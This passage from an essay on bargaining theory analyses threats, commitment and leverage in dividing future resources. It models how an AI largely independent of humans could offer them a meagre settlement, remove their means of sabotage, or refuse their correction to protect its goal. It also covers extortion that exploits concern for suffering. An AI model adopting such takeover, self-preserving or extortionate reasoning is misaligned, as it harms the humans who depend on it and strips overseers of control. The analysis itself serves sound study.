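| Neither threatens | 75, 5 | 85, 15 |
| Only C threatens | 72, 0 | 86, 14 |
| Only G threatens | 65, 4 | 80.5, 19.5 |
| Both threaten | 62, 0 | 81, 19 |

Each party is better off threatening whatever the other side does, so both threaten, and they settle on 81 and 19. The weaker party gets more than it would without threats, because its sabotage does a lot of damage relative to what it loses by carrying it out. The surplus also grows from 20 to 38, but only because the threats make disagreement worse.

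Although the bargain benefits both sides, the choice of threats is a contest in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. This allowed Nash to prove that the contest always has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same final division. With more than two parties, groups can make threats together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to that case in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*.

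### Credibility

C's threat is doubtful for the same reason as the setter's ruinous reversion point, since after a refusal C would rather keep 75 units than carry out the threat and have 72. Nash saw this problem, and his 1953 theory relies on an umpire who enforces threats as well as contracts, as the economist Eric van Damme explained at the Nobel seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues. Nash wrote that it is essential that the threatener "be compelled to carry out his threat". Without an umpire, most game theorists today would accept only threats that the threatener would still want to carry out after a refusal. Binmore and colleagues doubt that parties can often bind themselves in the way Nash needed, but they say that threats will dominate everything else where this is realistic.

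*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) examines how a party might bind itself. A buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows what it is worth to him. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now lose money at any higher price, so once the seller has seen the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets his price by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling thought that the usual talk of bargaining "strength" obscured this, since wealth, intelligence and military force can all be disadvantages to someone who needs to look unable to back down.

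The trick can fail if the seller reaches the third person and pays them a small sum to cancel the bet. It can also fail if both sides try it at once. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter in a culture where a certain oath is absolutely binding. Each signs an oath before the other's arrives, and their demands are incompatible, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

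Advanced AI might make binding commitments easier. One of Schelling's commitment devices is an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, and an automated system could be one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that superintelligence could allow iron-clad contracts, which would help parties who don't trust each other to trade. The same technology could presumably bind a party to a threat. But a controller whose power rests on being able to override all its systems may struggle to convince anyone that it cannot override a particular one. C would have to give up some control to make its threat believable, and might not want to.

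The ability to predict the other side could also matter. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an AI system that can predict human behaviour perfectly while humans cannot see into the system at all. There is an argument that the humans would win, because they can commit themselves knowing that the AI will see they mean it, whereas the AI cannot show them that it means its own commitments. The argument assumes that humans can commit themselves, but they often change their minds, and a perfect predictor would foresee that.

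Repeated interaction offers another way around the difficulty. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, studied two equally patient parties who affect each other's payoffs in every period until they sign a binding agreement. There is a small chance that either is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan and never optimizes. Ordinary parties benefit from imitating these types, and the two sides then try to outlast each other. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, each party can secure almost exactly what it would get in Nash's threat theory by demanding that share in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out its Nash threat until they agree. Only the final contract needs outside enforcement. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*,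 likewise conclude that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem in a long-running relationship than in Nash's single encounter.

How far this carries over to the division of space depends on the kind of harm. The model fits fairly well if C blockades G, since C could keep that up for a year and lift it on the day they agree. It fits less well if C threatens to destroy something for good, since C can do that only once and would have no reason to do it after the talks had failed.

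If C would gain by taking 4 of G's 5 units after a breakdown, as in the earlier example, G has no reason to doubt the threat. But G also has to believe that an agreement would stop C from taking the units anyway, and C may be no better at committing itself to leave them alone.

### Threats against what others care about

So far C has threatened only G's resources. G had just 5 units to lose, so C could gain at most 2.5, even if C lost nothing by carrying out the threat. People who care about what happens to others have much more to lose. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for purposes he thinks worthless. She need not enjoy cruelty or have anything against Bob to make this threat, since his concern for animals gives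 her leverage over him.

The threat formula shows how strong this kind of pressure can be. Suppose C commits to spending 2 of its units on creating suffering if there is no deal, and G would give up 30 units to prevent that suffering. Measured in units of resources, the disagreement point is now 73 for C and 5 − 30 = −25 for G. The difference is 98, so C gets 99 units and G gets 1. G has given up 14 of the 15 units it would have received without the threat, to prevent suffering that nobody would have thought of causing if G had not cared about it.

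G can't easily respond with a similar threat, because the concern for others that exposes a party to extortion also weakens its own threats. If C is indifferent to suffering, creating more of it would hurt G but not C. This makes k larger than h, so the threat fails by Nash's rule.

The controller could also be the victim. Suppose that C is the one who cares about suffering, and that G can spend 2 of its 5 units on causing suffering that C would give up 40 units to prevent. Then C's fallback drops to 35 and G's to 3, and they settle on 66 for C and 34 for G. The threat more than doubles G's share, even though G is small and has little to offer. It wouldn't work on a controller that values only its own galaxies. C might be able to stop G from carrying out the threat, and a controller with altruistic values would have a strong reason to make sure that it could.

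Forethought contrasts such threats with ordinary trade, where both sides are glad to have met. Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he pays her. If people with good values are less willing to threaten others, they could lose most of their resources to less scrupulous people, even if no one carries out a threat.

### When threats are carried out

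In Nash's theory, the parties always agree, so the suffering never happens. In real bargaining, some talks would fail. Schelling's two letter writers fail to agree because each commits itself before hearing from the other. Binmore and colleagues describe a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford, in which bargainers take positions without knowing how hard it will be to back down. Talks in the model sometimes fail, and making it harder to back down doesn't necessarily make failure rarer. Talks might also fail when a victim who refuses threats as a policy, to discourage them, meets a threatener who has already committed itself to carrying one out.

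A threatener can gain on average even if most victims refuse. In the example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, each party starts with 10,000. A victim who gives in loses 1,000 to the threatener. If the victim refuses and the threatener follows through, the victim loses everything and the threatener loses 500. A threatener who always followed through would therefore break even if one victim in three gave in, though it would have to carry out the other two threats. A victim who thought the threat more than 10% likely to be carried out would lose less on average by giving in.

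Forethought argues that even a low rate of executed threats could cost much of the value of a future in which many groups bargain with one another. The reason is that bad things may count for more than good ones, unit for unit. Suppose that 99% of all resources go to good purposes and 1% to carrying out threats, and that a unit spent on causing harm does w times as much bad as another unit does good. The value of the future, compared with one in which everything went to good purposes, is

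0.99 − 0.01 × w.

If w is 1, the loss is only 2%. If w is 50, half the value is lost, and if w is 99, all of it is. Above 99, the future is worse than an empty universe.

Two things could make w large. Preventing suffering may matter much more than creating happiness, as some moral views hold, or terrible things may take fewer resources to produce than the good things that would make up for them. Nash's rule suggests a reason to expect the second. The most profitable threats would hurt the victim a lot at little loss to the threatener, so bargainers would look for harms with a high w, and those harms would occur if talks failed. An average over all possible uses of resources would therefore understate the danger.

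How vulnerable a moral view is to threats also depends on whether it limits value and how it combines good and bad. Suppose that no future can be better than +100 or worse than −100. Without those limits, the good in a future would add up to 99 million and the harm from executed threats to 1 million. One kind of view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. The balance of 98 million is above the upper limit, so the future scores 100 and the threats make no difference. Another kind limits the good and the bad separately, so the good counts for +100, the bad for −100, and the total is zero. A vast universe makes this second kind of view more vulnerable, because even a tiny fraction of the universe's resources is enough to reach the lower limit.

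The next table shows how likely Forethought thinks a "mostly-great" future is if a small but meaningful fraction of resources goes to carrying out threats. A mostly-great future is one that achieves most of the value it could.

| How the view counts value | Bad weighs much more than good? | Mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the net total | No | Likely |
| Upper limit on the net total | Yes | Unlikely |
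| Good and bad limited separately | Either | Unlikely |
| No upper limit | No | Uncertain |
| No upper limit | Yes | Unlikely |

In the third row, the future is worth zero at best if the lower limit is at least as large in magnitude as the upper one, and its value is probably negative if the lower limit is much larger or does not exist. The doubt in the fourth row comes mainly from the poor prospects for trade between rival linear views, rather than from threats. That leaves only the first row reasonably safe. If threats could be prevented, Forethought thinks that all the views with an upper limit would have good prospects, and only the linear views would still have poor ones.

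All of this depends on how often threats would be made and carried out, and nobody has a good estimate. Forethought says it has not studied the question in depth and that little has been published on it, partly because people who work on threats worry that spreading the ideas will make threats more common. The argument is best read as conditional. If a meaningful fraction of resources went to carrying out threats, most moral views would count the result as a disaster.

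Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice, but doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. In the 100-unit example, a ban would deprive C of the 14 units it can extort from G, which gives C a reason to oppose it. C might still accept a ban if others could extort it in the same way, but a controller that doesn't care about anyone else's suffering has little to fear from such threats.

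## What leverage buys, and why parties without it get nothing

In the original example, G had 5 units to fall back on. Suppose instead that it has none, but can still strike, sabotage or fight if there is no deal, destroying k of the 100 units C would otherwise keep. The disagreement point is then 100 − k for C and 0 for G. The surplus is k, because a deal prevents the damage.

Under Nash bargaining with equal power, the parties split the surplus, so G gets k/2. If C makes the final offer, G gets nothing however large k is, because C only has to match what G would have after a refusal. G can get more by committing in advance to refuse anything below some minimum. C will grant any minimum smaller than k, since it would lose more if G refused. The table shows what G gets in each case.

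| Damage k | Nash, equal power | C makes the final offer | The same, but G is bound to refuse less than 90% of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 36 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 72 |

A powerless party gets nothing in either model. A party that can cause disruption gains the equivalent of half the damage it could do under Nash's rule, but in the setter model it gains nothing unless it can also commit to refusing the offer.

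A group with nothing to lose should find it easier to hold out, but C could still get G to give in by offering it half a unit. C would have lost 3 units by carrying out its threat to wreck G's 5 units, but here G ends up with 0 whether or not it sabotages C, so it lacks the usual reason to back down. The offer would give it one, because a group that cares only about resources would rather have half a unit than revenge.

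### Dependence and disruption

C might lose k because G attacks it, which is disruptive leverage, or because G stops supplying something C needs, which is leverage from C's dependence. Mohseni separates the two and asks when they are enough for a peaceful bargain to leave humans at least as well off as they were before advanced AI. Most earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI compared peace with war instead.

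Humans get a share x of all resources, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), the satiable formula from earlier. Before advanced AI, they hold everything and s is 1, so their payoff b is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then makes resources more productive for humans, which raises s. They can now reach the same payoff with a share of only 1/s, so if s is 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

The AI's output depends on how much it keeps and on whether humans cooperate. It produces

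κ(1 − x) if humans get at least a share m, and

θκ(1 − x) if they get less.

Here κ is the AI's capability (its output per unit of resources), and m is the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. The fraction θ is the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing without humans, to 1, where it loses nothing by doing without them.

If talks fail, humans lose a fraction δ of their former payoff b and keep (1 − δ)b. The AI gets κ(θ − γ), where γ is the damage humans can do, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The payoff b is the baseline for judging whether the relationship has been good for humans, but bargaining guarantees them only (1 − δ)b.

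Suppose that the AI cares only about its own output. It prefers a deal to a breakdown if κ(1 − x) is greater than κ(θ − γ), which means that

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term is the AI's dependence on humans and the second is their disruptive leverage. Humans need more than 1/s of the resources to be better off than before, so they can gain only if the two kinds of leverage together exceed 1/s. This condition is the core of Mohseni's Proposition 1, which also requires the human share to be at least m. The next table shows the most that the AI would give humans when s is 10, in which case they need more than 10% of the resources to be better off.

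| Independence θ | Humans can do no damage | Humans can do damage of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.94 | 6% | 14% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% |

In the third row, the AI's dependence on humans would not be enough to get them the tenth they need, but dependence and the threat of sabotage together would. The AI would then be giving up part of that share to avoid sabotage. It would keep less than 90% of its greatest possible output, though it could produce 94% in a world without humans, so it would do better if it could remove their means of sabotage. In the last row, humans would fall short of a tenth even with the threat of sabotage.

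Capability κ cancels out of the condition because an AI that becomes a thousand times more productive gains a thousand times as much both from cooperating with humans and from going its own way. Capability still matters indirectly, because γ measures losses as a fraction of what the AI could produce. Sabotage that destroys 50 units gives a γ of 0.5 against an AI that could produce 100 units, and 0.005 against one that could produce 10,000. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will be more independent, which seems plausible but does not follow from the model. For example, θ might never reach 1 if new tasks for humans kept appearing.

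Proposition 2 concerns what humans receive, which can be much less than the most the AI would give. Suppose θ is 0.5, m is 5%, and a breakdown would leave humans with 40% of their pre-AI payoff. The AI would give up to half of all resources for their cooperation. With equal bargaining power, the Nash solution gives humans about 17% of resources, and they end up about 30% better off than before AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives them 5%, just enough to keep them working, and they end up with 62% of their pre-AI payoff. They accept because a breakdown would leave them with only 40%. If a breakdown would instead leave them with 80%, they would refuse 5% of resources, and the AI would have to give them about 7%.

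An AI that depends heavily on humans may still leave them worse off. Mohseni tested this on 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. In 62% of them, the AI could have gained from a deal that left humans above their baseline, but an AI that didn't care about humans made such a deal in only 37%. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages are shares of the ranges Mohseni chose to test, not probabilities. In another computation, the AI gradually gained both independence and bargaining power. Humans fell below their baseline when its independence was only about a third, although a deal that was good for both sides remained possible until it reached two thirds.

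The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The total amount of AI is limited, so it would be most profitable to use AI where its advantage over humans is greatest and leave the rest to humans. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which Mohseni accepts. It implies that humans add something to production, so θ is below 1. But for humans to live as well as before, what they add must be worth more than the resources they need, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that. Smith mentions a similar exception himself. If energy can be turned into computing power, it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

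### Suppliers who can be replaced

Suppliers of an indispensable input gain nothing from a deal if any of several groups can provide it. Suppose that C needs chips, that an agreement to supply them would create a surplus of 30 units, and that the only group able to make them would have 1 unit without a deal. With equal bargaining power, this group gets 1 + 15 = 16. Now suppose that a second group with the same fallback of 1 can also make the chips. C still needs the chips, but it can get them from either group. If the first asks for 16, the second can ask for 15 and win the whole deal. The first then asks for 14, and the bidding continues until both ask for 1, which is what they would have had without a deal.

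This result is Mohseni's Proposition 8, and it holds however much the AI depends on the input. Unequal fallbacks help only a little. If one group would have 1 unit without a deal and the other 4, the first can ask for almost 4 before the second undercuts it. To earn more, the groups would have to bargain together, as workers do in a union. Human labour as a whole could therefore be worth a great deal to a controller while each worker gained almost nothing from that value.

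If several AI systems bid for the same human partners, competition between them raises the human share to 1 − θ, the full value of the cooperation. But that value falls to zero as θ approaches 1, however many systems bid. Copies of a single model also might not bid against one another.

The proposition also matters for plans to govern AI through the supply of chips and data centres. Whoever controls that supply has leverage over the AI, but others benefit only if the controlling group shares its gains. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5% of the population that controls the input stays above its baseline until the AI is 92% independent, even if the AI does not care about anyone. At 50% independence, the other 95% already need the AI to care about them a good deal. Most of this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and loses more in a conflict. When Mohseni gives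 both groups the same bargaining power and conflict losses, the majority also does well at 50% independence without any care from the AI.

If AI remains a tool, the same equations apply to the people who control it. For a government, θ becomes its ability to manage without its citizens' work, taxes and military service, and γ the damage they could do through strikes or revolt. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare such a government to states that depend on oil revenue in *Position*, which proposes taxing the use of AI models. A state that earns its income from oil, or from taxing AI capital, has less reason to look after its people than one that taxes their wages. Irwin and colleagues also say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi citizens receive a great deal from the state but have little say over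 it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens lose influence when a government doesn't need them than that they lose income, because income can also depend on what the rulers choose to give.

### The price of a settlement

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, is more optimistic. Barnett thinks an AI with goals unlike ours would probably rather negotiate than fight. War destroys things that both sides could use, so some settlement is better for both, unless they misjudge each other's strength, cannot trust each other's promises, or want something they cannot divide. Barnett considers peace more likely than war, but not certain.

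In the 100-unit example, Barnett's point is that k is greater than zero. But k is also the most humans can get, because the AI would rather fight than give up more than it would lose by fighting. If defeating humanity would use up 1 of the 100 units, humans can get at most 1 unit, and would get half a unit with equal bargaining power. So if k is small compared with what people need, an AI could prefer a settlement to war and still offer one that leaves most people far poorer than they are today.

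In the early years, when the AI has only the Earth to work with, humans seem to be in a weak bargaining position. Eight billion people living as densely as the population of Bangladesh would occupy about 4% of the world's land. They would also need farmland, which now takes up about a third of it. A fast-growing AI would have its own uses for land, energy and raw materials. To get the share they need, humans would have to be able to destroy about as much. If the AI ran on machines scattered around the world, it isn't clear that even all the nuclear weapons in existence would be enough.

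For an AI that wants galaxies, the sums are quite different. Every year of delay brings the edge of the reachable region about one light-year closer, in today's distances. With a radius of 16.6 billion light-years and 10 billion galaxies inside, the loss is

10 billion × 3 / 16.6 billion ≈ 1.8 galaxies a year.

If a war delayed the AI's expansion by five years, the AI would lose about nine galaxies. That is less than a billionth of the total, so γ is practically zero, but half of those galaxies would still be far more than humanity would need to live in luxury. To leave people the Earth, the AI would have to give up one planet and accept whatever delay came from building its first probes elsewhere.

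The AI would then choose the option with the shorter delay. Barnett's argument works if fighting humans would slow the AI down more than working around them. It fails if the AI could defeat them within days, needed the Earth's surface for its factories, or was too impatient to care about galaxies it would not reach for millions of years. The argument also depends on the AI keeping the bargain after it has left the Earth and has less to fear.

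Economic growth does not guarantee that people without leverage get anything. A larger s reduces the share of resources they need to be as well off as before AI, to only 1% at s = 100, but an AI that neither needs nor fears them still loses 1% of its output by providing it. Barnett adds that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees when the AI's goal is bounded and people want only consumption. However, people may also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI that values its goal has a reason to refuse that even if their consumption uses almost none of its resources.

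### Votes for peace

Rulers have made concessions to keep the peace before. Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the newly enfranchised used their votes to tax the rich. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite gave up power on these terms because it feared revolution.

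The elite could have kept its power and given the poor money, but the payments would have lasted only as long as the threat of revolution. Suppose that the poor get 10 a year under the elite and could get 20 with full redistribution, and that a revolution would give them 15 a year after the destruction. If a revolution is possible in only one year out of ten, the elite will redistribute fully only in that year, and the poor will average 11 a year. They do better to revolt when they get the chance. The vote gives them 20 every year, because it lets them set the taxes even after the threat has passed. If a revolution is possible in six years out of ten, temporary payments raise their average to 16, which is more than a revolution would give them, so the elite can keep its power.

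A group that poses a frequent threat can therefore win money, whereas a group that rarely poses one wins the right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction, under the same title as the original paper, to Proposition 1, which states the exact conditions for this result. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

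Testing the theory is hard, because a concession that works prevents the revolution that would have shown the threat was real. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore looked at revolutions in other countries, which could encourage a regime's opponents and frighten its rulers. They listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. To count, an event had to last at least a month and involve two or more armed blocs, each with substantial popular support and control over an important part of the state. They compared the 16 major events with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, and with the dates of suffrage reforms in a wider sample of 21.

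One more revolutionary event in Europe was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries. It was also associated with 75% higher odds of a reform, which would raise a 10% chance to about 16%. The link held after Aidt and Jensen controlled for income, education, urbanization, war, trade and inequality. They estimate that unmeasured differences between countries could explain the whole link only if they mattered at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones. This makes a causal link likely, though countries that were ready for reform may also have been more exposed to unrest abroad.

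Aidt, Leon and colleagues add evidence from two other settings in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. By causing riots, droughts in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007 raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. In England, rural riots in 1830 and 1831 helped reform-minded candidates in nearby constituencies. Without the riots, the reformers would probably not have won the majority that passed the Great Reform Act of 1832.

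They also quote an objection from Roger Congleton, who studied reforms between 1830 and 1930. Reformers nearly always used the existing constitutional procedures, no country had a large revolt before every reform, and many big demonstrations achieved nothing. The lack of revolts is weak evidence against the theory, since the theory is about revolts that a concession prevented. The failed demonstrations are stronger evidence, because they suggest that a crowd earns concessions only when the rulers believe it could win, and that other causes also mattered.

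Rulers could also respond with force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they prefer reform to repression if

σ > L / (1 − β),

where σ is the cost of repression, L is what they would lose each year under democracy, and β is the weight they give to next year compared with this one. If L is 5 and β is 0.95, democracy would cost them 100 in total. They extend the vote if repression would cost 150, and send in the troops if it would cost 20. The poor can be equally numerous and equally angry in both cases.

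Automation could make that difference. A strike does not hurt an employer whose machines can replace all the workers the next morning. An automated army would not desert to the crowd, and factories could replace its losses. In the formula, σ falls. A government with such machines might respond to a revolution in a neighboring country with repression, where its predecessors offered the vote. This assumes that the machines are reliable and that the opposition cannot hack or copy them.

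Votes won earlier might not protect people either. Several European countries, including Italy and Germany, lost their democracies between the world wars, contrary to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that an elite cannot take back the vote once it has granted it. A universal income paid by a government that no longer needed its people would be even less secure.

New media may already be weakening this kind of leverage. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) models revolt as a coordination problem, in which people join if they expect enough others to join. Personalized news feeds make this harder because their readers, unlike a crowd listening to a speech, don't all get the same message or know what others have heard. A million people can therefore share a grievance without knowing that others share it. In Ova's model, this leaves revolt possible only under extreme conditions.

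Ova also argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolution. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512 (0 is perfect equality and 1 is the maximum inequality). After taxes and benefits, the coefficient was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. This shows how much a government can choose to redistribute, but it hardly shows that fear of revolution is the reason, since few people would say Finland was closer to one.

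### Sabotage between states

Some states might keep the leverage that their citizens lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear balance. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, and because every state would know this, none would try. The rivals could corrupt the training of the state's models, attack its data centres through the internet, or bomb them. They would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to get out of control, since either outcome would threaten them.

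Suppose that a rival state, R, could destroy 40 of C's units, and that neither R nor G would have anything without a deal. If C and R have equal bargaining power, C gets 80 units and R gets 20. G gets nothing because it has no means of sabotage, so neither C nor R needs its consent. A third state could get part of R's gains only if R chose to share them or needed its help, for example as a base for an attack. Within R, the 20 units would go to whoever controlled the sabotage.

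The plan would also help keep this leverage in few hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want the major powers to stop AI chips and dangerous capabilities from reaching "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They have good reason to, since such groups might use AI to make biological weapons. But keeping the means of disruption from terrorists also leaves everyone outside the great powers with less to bargain with.

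How well such deterrence would work is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers already deter each other this way, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They recommend building data centres far from cities, opening them to inspection, and telling rivals in advance which steps would provoke which response. But a rival still has to notice a dangerous project in time and be willing to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It probably had the means to do damage but decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A state gains little from such a threat once the other side has learned to expect restraint.

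R's threat also comes earlier than G's threat of sabotage in the 100-unit example, because it is meant to prevent a controller from emerging and G's is aimed at one that already exists. If the deterrence held, no state could offer the others terms on its own, and each would enter later talks with a much better fallback. If it failed even once, the winner might be able to protect its data centres and reduce k to zero.

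### Those who cannot bargain

A party can be needed and still have no leverage. American farms once relied heavily on horses and mules, so in Mohseni's terms the farmers' independence was low. But although a mule could refuse to work, it could not offer to work in return for better pasture. Working animals therefore got roughly what kept them working, which is what humans get in the model from an AI with all the bargaining power. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules when tractors and motor vehicles arrived. The same has happened inside cells. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, began as partners of the cells they live in. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

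Most animals are in a weaker position than the mules, because nobody needs their work. They cannot do enough damage to matter, and they cannot accept or refuse an offer. In a bargain over space, they have no disagreement payoff that anyone has to match. The bargaining parties' wishes alone would determine whether a settled planet has wild animals and what their lives are like.

Future people could speak for themselves, but only after the bargain is over, so they can't withhold labour from the people making it or sabotage them. If the first division of the galaxies lasted for billions of years, nearly everyone who lived under it would be born too late to take part, and the division would also determine which of them were born at all. Later generations might gain leverage because colonists can rebel, but a settlement that put an incorruptible guard on every probe would prevent this.

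Those who cannot bargain depend on someone who cares about them and has leverage. Suppose that G gets 15 units, as in the Nash solution to the original example, and devotes a fifth of them, or 3 units, to animal welfare. That amount depends on G's power and priorities, and it would be the same if there were a thousand times as many animals or they could suffer a thousand times as much. If C made the final offer, G would get only 5 units, and the animals would get 1 at the same rate.

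## Counter-offers, hidden information and refusal

In the 100-unit example, C took the whole surplus with its final offer because G could not make a counter-offer, C knew exactly what G would accept, and G accepted anything at least as good as no deal. In real negotiations, one or more of these assumptions often fails, which can change G's share a great deal.

### Taking turns

Suppose two parties are dividing 100 units and neither gets anything without a deal. If one party makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse, the proposer keeps all 100. But if the other party can refuse and make a final counter-offer, and neither loses anything by waiting, the second party refuses the first offer and keeps all 100 itself. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a course on microeconomic theory, uses these two games to show how much the outcome depends on who makes the last offer.

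Waiting usually makes a payoff worth less. Economists measure this loss with a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a unit that arrives one round later. If δ is 0.9, the second party's 100 units in the next round are worth 90 now, so it will accept 90 and the first party keeps 10. With three rounds, the first party again makes the final offer, and it keeps 91. The table continues the calculation.

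| Number of rounds | First proposer keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 10 | 34 |
| 11 | 69 |
| 50 | 52 |
| 51 | 53 |

The last word is worth a great deal when it is close and almost nothing when it is far away. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the case in which there is no last round at all and the parties simply take turns until one accepts. Let x be the fraction that the first party keeps when it proposes, and y the fraction that the second keeps when it proposes. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

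1 − x = δ₂ × y and 1 − y = δ₁ × x,

which together give

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

| First mover's δ | Second mover's δ | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 91.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9.2 | 90.8 |

The first offer is accepted in every row, so nobody waits. Moving first is worth little, and the more patient party gets over 90 units whether it moves first or second. Even this small advantage depends on the rules. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) models a game in which both parties can visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. As the number of rounds grows and the cost shrinks, the division in the first row reverses, so the second mover gets the 52.6 units.

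If C and G keep receiving their 75 and 5 units while they negotiate, they are bargaining only over the surplus of 20, taking turns to propose a split. With equal discount factors of 0.9 and C moving first, C ends up with 85.5 units and G with 14.5, close to the Nash solution of 85 and 15. Being able to make counter-offers therefore gains G almost 10 units, as long as G is about as patient as C.

With more than two parties, the theory gives much less guidance. Osborne notes that if everyone has to agree, any division can be an equilibrium. If each party always makes the same offer and uses the same rule for accepting, only one division is an equilibrium, but he doubts that this is clearly the right one to pick.

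### Walking out

An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks. Its effects can be very different from those of a disagreement payoff.

Suppose C and G are dividing 100 units. If neither receives anything during the talks and both are equally and extremely patient, they would get 50 each. Now suppose G has a fallback worth v, while C gets nothing if the talks end. In the middle column of the table, an outside event may end the talks at any time. In the last column, the talks end only if G responds to an offer by leaving.

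| G's fallback v | G's share if an event may end the talks | G's share if G must choose to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

In the last column, a fallback of 40 has no effect because C knows that G would give up 50 by taking it. An option matters only if it is worth more than the party would get without it, in which case the party gets exactly what the option is worth. When an outside event could end the talks, there is no doubt about whether a party would really leave, because nobody has to choose to.

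Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the two predictions against each other and found that the one about walking out did well in comparison. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, are more cautious. They study a seller with two possible buyers who value the good differently. If the good is worth 10 to one buyer and 7 to the other, the outside option principle predicts a price of 7. If the second buyer's value is 4, it predicts 5, as though that buyer did not exist. Patient players reach these prices if their behaviour depends only on the current state of the bargaining. If it can also depend on earlier events, the price can be anything from 5 to 10 in both cases, and costly delays are possible.

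In the original example, the principle would help G, the weaker side. If C's 75 units were an outside option, available only by leaving the talks, C would get exactly 75 and G would get the other 25. But a controller would probably keep using its 75 units during the talks, and the division would then return to roughly 85 for C and 15 for G.

When a party can leave also matters. Osborne points out that there are several equilibria if a party can walk out just after the other refuses its offer. In some of them, C could credibly threaten to leave unless G took 5 units, because C would lose nothing by leaving. C would then regain most of the power of a final offer.

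### When only one side can propose

In Rubinstein's model, extra rounds weaken the first proposer because the other side proposes in half of them. If C makes every proposal, extra rounds can strengthen C.

Ali and colleagues study a setter who makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds. A proposal that passes becomes the new default, voters then choose between that default and the next proposal, and the default after the last vote takes effect. The setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting default, even though it cannot commit to a plan and the voters foresee everything it will do.

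The earlier example with three groups shows how, if C needs two approvals for each proposal.

| | C | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 53 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| After round 1 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(C wins over otherwise indifferent groups by offering them amounts too small to appear in the table.) Short-sighted groups would fall for this. Groups 1 and 2 would approve the first step, Groups 1 and 3 the second, and Groups 2 and 3 the third.

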